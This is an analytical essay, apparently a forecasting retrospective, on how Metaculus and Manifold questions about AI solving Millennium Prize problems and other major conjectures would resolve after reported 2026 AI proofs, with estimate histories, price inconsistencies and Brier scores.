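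A NO is more likely to come from the way the Clay Institute assigns credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge may well publish a readable paper on Navier–Stokes before OpenAI does, if OpenAI ever does. The Institute could then give them the prize, or split it between them and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A resolver who follows the award would then treat people as the official solvers of the next Millennium problem, even though an AI solved it first. This seems less likely than a YES but is a real possibility, and the question isn't due to resolve until the end of 2034.

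### Independence and a journal in question 28536

Metaculus question 28536 requires the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, so it remains open whether or not the proof is correct. It also requires an AI to "solve" a Millennium problem, and this condition is met if proving statement C is enough. The words "proof or disproof" in the question's title cover a proof that solutions break down.

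The mismatch that Hansen's team found is a serious obstacle here, because referees normally judge the paper, and the formal proof may not support the paper's argument. OpenAI or somebody else could write a new paper based on the Lean code. If outside mathematicians wrote it, the resolver would have to decide whether a journal had published the AI's proof or a human proof based on it. Counting it as the AI's proof is the better reading, provided the mathematicians say where the argument came from.

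Whether the agents were "operating independently" is disputed. Nobody is known to have given them a mathematical hint, and OpenAI tried all four versions of the problem. But people chose the problem, and the European Mathematical Society writes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges a collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes "autonomous AI agents" working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The September proof probably qualifies if independence means solving an assigned problem without hints, but not if it also means choosing the problem.

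The Riemann proof is a much weaker candidate, since Alpöge says he guided the early work himself.

If a journal publishes a qualifying proof before 2030, when the question's range of dates starts, the exact date makes no difference.

### The Manifold Millennium markets

Manifold's market on solving a Millennium problem before 2030, and the related markets for 2035 and 2050, list "Navier–Stokes Existence and Smoothness" as one of six eligible problems. Their evidence requirement has not yet been met. It can be met with a peer-reviewed paper or an officially accepted submission to the Clay Institute, but the Institute does not take direct submissions, so in practice only a paper will do. For the earliest market, a journal must publish that paper by the end of 2029.

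The autonomy clause allows prompts but no new mathematical insights from people. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy shouldn't count against the AI, because they had already published it and the agents could read it like any other mathematician. Three other facts could count against it:

- If the model learned from Buckmaster's drafts, it may have received unpublished insights from people working on almost the same problem. OpenAI denies this.
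- The clause mentions only publicly available training data. OpenAI uses some customers' conversations to improve its models, so a very literal reader could disqualify the proof even if OpenAI is right about Buckmaster.
- The "mathematicians and AI models working together" in the European Mathematical Society's statement may have done more than check the formatting. The statement doesn't describe their part.

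A creator who accepts OpenAI's account could reasonably resolve YES once a journal publishes the proof. The Riemann proof fails this clause because a person contributed a new mathematical insight, even if Claude contributed most of the rest. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches and guided Claude to the right setting, before Claude "began to leave me in awe".

Manifold has two markets on the year of the solution. The one that counts preprints would use 2026 for the Navier–Stokes proof once a qualifying paper exists, because OpenAI made the proof public that year. The other would use the year of the journal article. Both would resolve to the 2025–2029 bracket unless journal publication were delayed past 2029.

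Grothenfla's market for a solution before 2032 is easier to resolve. If OpenAI's account is true, its model is clearly the "principal solver", and a few human contributions would not change that. The Riemann proof could also qualify, since Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Both proofs still need to be published in a journal and generally accepted by mathematicians. The market doesn't require the Institute's two-year wait, so it could resolve YES well before the Institute decides.

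A third Manifold market, *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025*, has a looser standard, requiring only a solution "with the help of AI". It would easily have resolved YES with a later deadline, but under its rules every answer resolves NO because the first credible solution came eight months too late.

OpenAI's proof does not resolve the market on Javier Gómez Serrano and Google DeepMind to YES, because that market concerns a particular team. Manifold's page refers to a January 2025 interview in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he expected a solution within a year or a year and a half. That period ended in the summer of 2026. The team could still publish a proof of blow-up without a force, but the market depends on experts' agreement, and they would have to decide whether this counts as solving a problem that has already been solved.

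The market on whether OpenAI would find the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2027 should resolve NO, because someone else has published a proof that the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified. In AJama's market on the hypothesis, "Human-AI Collaboration" fits Alpöge's account better than "AI Model", although the journal requirement has not yet been met.

### Barnett's market, with three candidates

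The rules on Manifold's page for Barnett's market allow any conjecture on one of three lists, including the Clay Institute's. The market therefore has more candidates than the other questions, but none meets every condition yet.

| Clause | Jacobian counterexample | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conjecture | Only if it is on the Open Problem Garden website | Met | Met |
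| Full solution | Met | Met under the official statement | Met |
| Journal article, then six months without a retraction or refutation | Pending | Pending | Pending |
| Article attributes the solution to an AI and explains its role | Pending | Pending | Pending |
| AI found the main breakthrough by itself | Likely, but the prompts are secret | Disputed | Doubtful, because of Alpöge's part |
| A short summary would have let a human finish within a year | Met | Doubtful | Very doubtful |

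The Jacobian counterexample passes the summary test most easily, because it is only three lines long. But the Jacobian conjecture isn't a Clay problem, and Guy's book covers number theory, so the conjecture could count as "important" only through the Open Problem Garden. The article also has no obvious author. Other mathematicians have written papers about the counterexample, but only Alpöge knows what he asked Claude and can describe the AI's role with authority.

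For Navier–Stokes, it is difficult to decide which idea was the "primary breakthrough". The AI may deserve the credit if it was the vortex in which the large terms cancel, but people had already thought of using a force. The article also has to show how the AI's idea differs from earlier approaches, which is hard because the proof follows a strategy closely related to them.

The necessity condition is harder to meet, because it requires an explanation of why the problem would remain unsolved without the AI's discovery. Before OpenAI announced anything, Tao had written that it looked very feasible to finish the problem in the near future with Alpöge and Buckmaster's method. OpenAI could fairly reply that this method also relied heavily on AI, so Tao's forecast doesn't show that people would have solved the problem alone. But that reply would credit some of the breakthrough to Claude and to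 OpenAI models other than the system that found the proof.

In Barnett's summary test, the mathematician has one year and can use no AI more advanced than those of 2015. Buckmaster and Alpöge knew the published strategy and had the best AI models available. After about a year, they had solved the Euler equations but not Navier–Stokes. This suggests that a short summary may not have been enough for someone working without AI, but it isn't conclusive, because they did not know about OpenAI's vortex.

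The Riemann proof almost certainly fails the same test. Rubinstein needed 265 pages just to reduce it to thirteen unproved statements. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, but he expects others to simplify the proof greatly. If they do, an idea that now seems impossible to summarize could fit into 5,000 words a few years later. The test also has no rule for whose summary counts.

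Barnett could resolve this market YES in the spirit of the question, since an AI has done what the title describes. But NO is still quite possible under a strict reading of the rules, even with three years left.

### Where the force and the code matter

Bolton Bailey's Manifold list of theorems to be proved in Lean by the end of 2028 has two entries on Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, one for a proof and one for a counterexample. Both are labelled "unbounded", which presumably means that the fluid fills all of space, so the proof corresponds to A and the counterexample to C.

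The name of the counterexample entry doesn't make clear whether the force is allowed. Bailey promises to resolve such ambiguities in favour of the most plausible formulation at the time he added the entry. The official statement allows a force, so OpenAI's proof should count. The code is already in a public repository, and nobody needs to publish a paper. Hansen's finding is therefore much less damaging here than for the journal questions. If the Lean code proves the right theorem, it doesn't matter that the paper contains a different argument.

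Acceptance by the Lean community is the only condition still pending. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib issued a joint certificate for the Riemann proof, but no such certificate is known for OpenAI's proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, which is good evidence, though he is one expert. The question looks very likely to resolve YES by the end of 2028.

OpenAI's proof doesn't affect the positive entry, because a blow-up with a force doesn't rule out A, so in principle both entries could resolve YES. If the unforced blow-up of 20 November is correct, the positive entry can't resolve YES.

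The same difference matters for another Navier–Stokes question that Metaculus (2021) lists, which asks when somebody will prove the "existence and smoothness conjecture" false. That name usually refers to A and B, and OpenAI refuted neither. A Metaculus administrator who follows the wording closely should not resolve the question until somebody has checked the unforced proof.

Floris van Doorn's list of 129 conjectures doesn't include Navier–Stokes, so neither the forced nor the unforced proof can affect his market. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, but he would have to decide whether Claude did more than 90% of the work.

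### Seven hundred manuscripts and half a problem

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

One OpenAI manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, for abelian varieties with complex multiplication. Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, and those with complex multiplication have unusually many symmetries. The full conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Roughly, it predicts that certain features of such a shape, detectable by calculus and topology, always come from smaller shapes inside it that polynomials also define.

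This is a substantial case. James Milne showed in 1999 that it would imply the Tate conjecture, another well-known problem, for abelian varieties over finite fields. But it resolves none of the forecasting questions. The Clay Institute considers only complete solutions, Barnett's market requires the AI to "fully" solve a conjecture, and van Doorn requires all parts of a conjecture or its strongest version. The Hodge entry on Bailey's list would also require a proof of the general theorem.

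If the special case had turned out to be false, it would have settled the whole Hodge conjecture, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. Similarly, one map refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and one flow would be enough to prove version C of the Navier–Stokes problem. A forecaster who expects AI to be best at finding unusual examples should therefore give more weight to conjectures that might be false.

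The Yang–Mills problem is a better test of a partial result because it has two official parts. The first is to show that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. The second is to show that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part on 26 October, and a committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November.

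The committee checked that OpenAI's Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem, but did not claim to understand the 1,147-page informal proof, which OpenAI had still not released. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the result a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. He said the proof builds on work Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and guessed that a solution to the mass gap is "pretty far off".

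OpenAI's existence proof should not resolve any market on the Millennium problems YES, since a full solution also requires proving the mass gap. The proof could matter later for the autonomy clauses. If a person proves the mass gap and relies on OpenAI's proof for existence, an AI will have solved half of a Millennium problem, and it would be unclear who counts as the "principal solver".

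## How the estimates moved, and how they score

The newest stored copies of the forecasting questions date from June 2026, a month before the Jacobian counterexample. They record forecasters' expectations before the results of that summer and autumn, but not their reactions.

The table lists the estimates under short descriptions, with the number of forecasters or traders in brackets where a copy includes it. The question about top-50 journals is Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published in a top 50*. Timothy Johnson's Manifold market on Epoch AI's hardest problems was still titled *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* in March 2026. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* covers a solution by anyone, human or AI.

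| Question | Site | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the next Millennium problem (4923) | isinlor on Metaculus | 40%, Dec 2024 (223); 38%, Nov 2025 (230) |
| Date an independent AI solves one (28536) | Metaculus | Oct 2039, Nov 2024; Dec 2033, early 2025 (14); Jul 2036, Jul 2025 (16); Aug 2035, Aug 2025 (18); Jun 2035, Nov 2025 (20) |
| AI solves one before July 2025 (17432) | Metaculus | 1%, Nov 2024 (73); 0.8%, Jan 2025 (75); 0.1%, at closing (87) |
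| Anybody solves one before 2028 | Metaculus | 58%, closed by Jan 2025 (182) |
| AI-written paper in a top-50 journal (11929) | Metaculus | Jun 2029, Jan 2025 (22); Nov 2027, Jun 2026 (23) |
| Program as author in the *Annals* (4880) | Metaculus | Dec 2028, Jun 2026 (32) |
| Important conjecture before 2030 (Barnett) | Manifold | 80%, Jan 2025 (273); 76%, Apr 2025 (274); 71%, Jul 2025 (275) |
| One of 129 conjectures before 2027 (van Doorn) | Manifold | 18%, Oct 2025 (16); 13%, Dec 2025 (19); 29%, Apr 2026 (24); 21%, Jun 2026 (31) |
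| AI solves a Millennium problem by the end of 2028 (Wiklendt) | Manifold | 40%, about Jan 2025; 24%, Apr 2025 (86); 27%, May 2026 (117) |
| The same before 2030 | Manifold | 50%, about Jan 2025; 31%, Jul 2025 (173) |
| The same before 2032 (Grothenfla) | Manifold | 39%, May 2025 (10); 35%, Jul 2025 (11) |
| The same before 2035 | Manifold | 50%, Feb 2026 (101) |
| The same before 2050 | Manifold | 86%, about Jan 2025; 84%, Oct 2025 (41) |
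| Epoch "breakthrough" by the end of 2027 (Johnson) | Manifold | 49%, early Mar 2026 (11); 56%, late Mar 2026 (28); 51%, Apr 2026 (46); 53%, Jun 2026 |
| Fermat in Lean by the end of 2028 (Bailey) | Manifold | 34%, May 2025 (10); 78%, Oct 2025 (15); 63%, Apr 2026 (22) |
| Fermat merged into Mathlib in 2026 | Manifold | 11%, Mar 2026 (13); 9%, May 2026 (15) |
| Modularity theorem by May 2029 | Manifold | 65%, Jul 2025 (28); 74%, Oct 2025 (28) |

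### Old forecasts in new copies

The date on a stored copy can be much later than the data in it. A copy of Metaculus question 28536 stored on 19 June 2026 gives a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. The question had 16 forecasters on 4 July 2025, 18 on 11 August and 20 in November, so the copy almost certainly shows data from between 4 July and 11 August 2025. The table omits this copy.

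Several of the early Millennium prices come from a list of related Manifold markets that was stored in mid-2025 but probably dates from about January. The list has Barnett's market at 80%, which was its price in January 2025. By April the price had fallen to 76%.

Even a recent copy can contain stale forecasts. In June 2026, Metaculus still listed a question about when the forum LessWrong would first curate an AI-written post, with a "current estimate" of 4 September 2025. Either the event had happened and nobody had resolved the question, or its 14 forecasters had forgotten about it.

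### Groups too small for a trend

Between November 2024 and early 2025, the median for question 28536 moved almost six years earlier, from October 2039 to December 2033. By July it had moved two and a half years later, although only two more people had joined. It then drifted earlier, to June 2035. Nothing in the news explains these changes, but with only 14 to 20 forecasters, the median can move this much without any news.

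The site also groups all dates before 2030 together, so the forecasts don't show when in that period people expect a journal to publish an AI's proof. On Metaculus, the probability of publication before 2030 was 39.3% in early 2025 and 26.8% that August. The published figures would have been the same if everyone who expected publication in 2029 had expected it in 2027 instead.

That lump of probability at least applies to a fixed deadline, so it can be compared with other forecasts. It stood at 27.8% on 4 July 2025. Eight days later, the Manifold market on an AI solution before 2030, which had similar rules on autonomy and publication, stood at 31%. The two groups of forecasters seem to have been largely separate, and they roughly agreed.

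The shift in question 11929 looks more like a real change. Its median moved from June 2029 to November 2027 within 17 months, while only one forecaster joined. But Metaculus's weighting formula gives the newest 5 of 23 forecasts half the weight, so a few people could have caused the whole shift.

The newest 19 or so of the 230 forecasts on question 4923 carry half the weight, so the stability of its estimate is more informative. The estimate was 40% in December 2024 and 38% eleven months later. On the earlier date, half of the forecasts lay between 20% and 65% on the page of isinlor's question. Between those dates, AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Fortune (2026) treats as the start of the rapid progress on unsolved mathematics. The forecasters apparently did not think this result made an AI more likely to win the race.

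### Prices that contradict each other

On 12 July 2025, the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 stood at 55% on one Manifold market and 31% on another from the same family. The first market uses the date of the solution's journal article and the second uses the date of its first public version, so the first price should have been lower.

A trader could have bought NO on 2025–2029 at 0.45 in the first market and YES at 0.31 in the separate market on a solution before 2030. In nearly every case one of these shares pays out, so 0.76 mana would have returned 1. Nobody had closed the gap. Traders had bet only 2,400 mana in the first market, compared with 66,000 in the other, so there was little to gain, and the trader would have had to wait more than four years for it.

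Bolton Bailey's formalization markets on Manifold had a similar problem. The modularity theorem stood at 65% in July 2025, while Fermat's Last Theorem, whose deadline was only four months earlier, had been at 34% that May. Formalizing Fermat requires only a special case of modularity (plus some other large theorems) and has a funded project, so it makes little sense for Fermat to be 31 points lower. By October, Fermat had risen to 78%, in a market where traders had bet a total of 496 mana across seven theorems. The rise may have been a correction of this mistake as much as a response to news about AI. The later fall to 63% doesn't necessarily mean that traders had become more pessimistic, either.

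Two Metaculus forecasts also contradicted each other. The question about whether anybody would find a solution before 2028 closed at 58%. In November 2024, another question, about the date of the next solution, had a median of October 2031, which implies less than a 50% chance before 2028. Because the first question had closed, forecasters who had changed their minds could no longer update the 58%. After OpenAI's proof, the 58% looks like the better forecast.

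### The event and the criteria

A question about a proof resolves YES only if the event happens and meets the criteria, so

P(YES) = P(event) × P(criteria met, given the event).

The trader in Barnett's market who put the event at "90%+" thought the conditions on the article made YES less likely, "maybe as low as 40%+". If 40% is the chance that the conditions are met given that the event happens, the chance of YES is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. If 40% is the overall chance of YES, the chance that the conditions are met given the event is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. Either way, the trader's estimate for YES is far below the market's 76% on Manifold in April 2025.

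The formula also sets a minimum for the other traders' estimates, because neither factor can be above 1 and so neither can be smaller than the product. The market's price in July 2025 was 71%, which implies at least a 71% chance that an AI solution would meet all the criteria. That is very optimistic, given that the rules require the article to show that the conjecture would have remained unsolved without the AI. Perhaps traders expected Barnett to be lenient, or hadn't read that part of the rules.

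The list of related markets from about January 2025 shows a 69% chance that AI will be part of the solution of the next Millennium problem and a 40% chance that an AI will solve it. An AI solving the problem is one way for AI to be part of the solution, so the prices imply a 40/69, or 58%, chance that a solution involving AI would count as the AI's own. Different people traded in the two markets, but the figure is plausible. The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of case in which the two markets could resolve differently.

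One can try the same calculation for Fermat. If the 63% on Bailey's list in April 2026 reflected a constant daily chance until the end of 2028, the chance of an accepted formal proof by the end of 2026 was about 21%. The Mathlib market stood at 9% in May, which implies that a finished proof had a better than 40% chance of reaching Mathlib in time. But Buzzard had already explained on that market's page why a finished proof almost certainly wouldn't go into Mathlib at first. So 9% was probably too high for the rule as written, unless the Mathlib traders expected a proof much sooner than those on Bailey's list did.

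### Chances per year

Floris van Doorn's market has a separate price for each deadline, from which one can calculate a chance for each year. On 18 April 2026, Manifold had "before 2027" at 29% and "before 2028" at 42%. The difference, 13 points, is the chance that the first success comes in 2027. To get the chance for 2027 if nothing happens earlier, one divides by the probability that nothing does:

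(42 − 29) / (100 − 29) = 18%.

The table shows the same calculation for other years, using also the prices from October 2025 on Manifold and from December 2025 on Manifold.

| Year | Oct 2025 prices | Dec 2025 prices | Apr 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 10% | 29% (rest of the year) |
| 2027 | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| 2028 | 23% | 21% | 14% |
| 2029 | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 2030 | 28% | 23% | 15% |
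| 2031 | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 2032 | 0% | −6% | −6% |
| 2039 | 64% | 64% | 5% |

The first two rows are believable, rising as one would expect during rapid progress. Much of the rest is noise, because nobody could have had a reason to expect 2029 to be an unusually bad year for AI mathematics or 2039 an exceptionally good one.

The negative chances for 2032 are impossible, because any proof posted before 2032 also meets the 2033 deadline. Yet "before 2032" stood at 65% and "before 2033" at 63% in December, and at 68% and 66% in April. In either month, buying YES on the later deadline and NO on the earlier one would have cost 0.98 mana and paid at least 1. A guaranteed profit of 0.02 mana after six years evidently attracts no one, so the prices for distant years mostly reflect the last bettor's view.

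A base rate from before AI helps in assessing the believable rows. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years to the history of remembered conjectures. At that rate, mathematicians settle about 0.6% of open conjectures a year, or roughly 0.76 a year from Wikipedia's list of 129. The April traders gave AI an 18% chance of at least one success in 2027, which corresponds to about 0.2 successes a year, around a quarter of the historical human rate. This comparison probably overstates the human rate, because Wikipedia's list contains only conjectures that have survived so far. AI Impacts also warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone has solved them.

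Approaching deadlines explain some of the declines. If an event has the same chance of happening each day, the probability that it happens before a fixed deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches. This effect alone would have lowered the Mathlib market on Manifold from 11% on 8 March 2026 to 8.8% by 9 May, when it stood at 9%. It would have lowered the probability for Van Doorn's "before 2027" from 29% to 24% by early June, when it was actually 21%.

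The unit distance result, which Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model, came between those two copies. Adjusted for the time that passed between them, the price fell only three points, which is very little in a market with 31 traders.

The price in Barnett's market fell from 80% in January 2025 to 71% in July. The passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 76%. Only two new traders had joined, so a few bets may have been enough to cause the other five points of the fall.

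### Brier scores

The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of studies on AI forecasters, mentions a system whose average score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after a statistical adjustment. Differences that small can matter when researchers average scores over many questions.

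The questions with deadlines in 2025 have very good scores. Question 17432 stood at 1% in November 2024 and resolved No, for a score of 0.0001. The Manifold market with the same deadline also stood at 1% in April 2025 and has the same score. Van Doorn's "before 2026" question stood at 17% in October 2025, for a score of 0.029, and at 3% in December, for a score of 0.0009.

These scores are very weak evidence of forecasting skill. Two of the markets depended on the same fact, that AI had not solved a Millennium problem by the middle of 2025, and a forecaster who gave every event a 0% chance would have scored a perfect 0. Only the October price was noticeably wrong. It implied a 17% chance that AI would settle a listed conjecture within nine weeks but, as the table of yearly chances shows, only a 1% chance for the whole of 2026.

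No later rulings are known for the other questions, so the next table gives both possible scores for the last estimate.

| Question | Last estimate | Score if YES | Score if NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves the next Millennium problem (4923) | 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Important conjecture before 2030 (Barnett) | 71% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| One of 129 conjectures before 2027, April | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| The same, June | 21% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
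| Millennium problem by the end of 2028 (Wiklendt) | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Millennium problem before 2032 | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Epoch "breakthrough" by the end of 2027 | 53% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Fermat in Lean by the end of 2028 | 63% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Navier–Stokes counterexample in Lean by the end of 2028 | 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Fermat merged into Mathlib in 2026 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
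| Modularity theorem by May 2029 | 74% | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Six of the estimates already have a likely outcome under their written criteria. YES looks more likely for question 4923, for "before 2027" in van Doorn's market, and for the Fermat and Navier–Stokes entries on Bailey's list. NO looks more likely for the Mathlib market and for the market on OpenAI proving the Riemann hypothesis first, which stood at 3%. If all six resolve that way, the latest estimates will have an average Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time.

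However, this average is biased, because a question with a deadline in 2028 or later can end early only if the event happens. The questions one can score in 2026 therefore include too many of the forecasters' failures. Only three of the six have deadlines at the end of 2026, and those average 0.21. Three questions are too few to judge any forecaster, especially since one of them depends on whether van Doorn accepts a joke on social media as evidence.

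Manifold's claim that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability is weak evidence that the markets in this table are accurate. The figure is the company's own, and it is an average over a great many markets. If AI turns out to be much better at mathematics than traders expected, all the markets in the table will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging over them won't cancel the errors.

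### Slow forecasters or strict criteria

Forecasters who gave low estimates before September 2026 may have been slow to see how quickly AI was improving, or they may have seen it and doubted that the results would satisfy the rules.

The best evidence that the estimates moved slowly comes from questions with few rules. Wiklendt's market has no journal requirement, and he said that an AI's correct answer to a plain prompt would "very much count". Its price on Manifold was 24% in April 2025 and 27% on 9 May 2026. Four months later, OpenAI announced what Scientific American describes as only the second solution of a Millennium problem. (The market's title says the end of 2028, but it closes at the end of 2027, which may have lowered the price a little.) On Bailey's list, the question about a formal Navier–Stokes counterexample required neither an autonomous AI nor journal publication, and traders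 put it at 17%.

The Metaculus question about the date of the next Millennium Prize solution doesn't require the solver to be an AI. In November 2025, its 61 forecasters had a median of September 2031 and a lower quartile of October 2028. The accuracy of that forecast depends on which date counts as the solution. If it is September 2026, the solution came five years before the median. But if the resolver waits for the Clay Institute to recognize the solution, the date could easily fall in 2029 or later, within the range the forecasters thought most likely.

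The Fermat markets are the best evidence for the other explanation. The market on Bailey's list, which had a looser rule, stood at 63%, and the Mathlib market at 9%. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete proof in September, and both prices now appear to have been on the right side of 50%. The Mathlib market's earlier deadline explains part of the gap, but at least one trader bought NO in that market right after Buzzard described how merging works.

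Rules about publication also gave forecasters good reason for caution. Scientific American reported that, as of early 2026, no major mathematics journal had published a peer-reviewed proof that cited the use of language models. That August, *Hurtling through 2026* graded a prediction that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. It called the prediction ambiguous because several people doubted that AI agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves, even though the agents had by then found formally checked answers to more than a dozen open questions.

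But traders apparently didn't price in the rules carefully, since the strictest questions didn't have the lowest prices. Barnett's market had the most demanding criteria and one of the highest prices. This is partly because his lists contain more problems, and easier ones, than the others. But that doesn't explain the 55% and 31% prices on the same day, when the question with the stricter date rule had the higher price.

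The traders underestimated what happened, but by less than many people who knew the field better. Litt told Epoch AI in a January 2026 interview that AI might resolve "mildly interesting conjectures" within a year, and Scientific American wrote at about that time that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems. The traders were bolder, giving a listed conjecture a 13% chance in December and 29% in April.

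A price from August 2026 would distinguish the two explanations better than any of the evidence above. The Jacobian counterexample was public by then, so the price of "before 2027" in van Doorn's market depended almost entirely on how traders expected him to apply his rules. If the price jumped to 90%, worries about the rules can't explain the 21% in June. If it rose only to 40%, the June price is consistent with traders having given AI a roughly even chance (21/40) of settling a listed conjecture that year.
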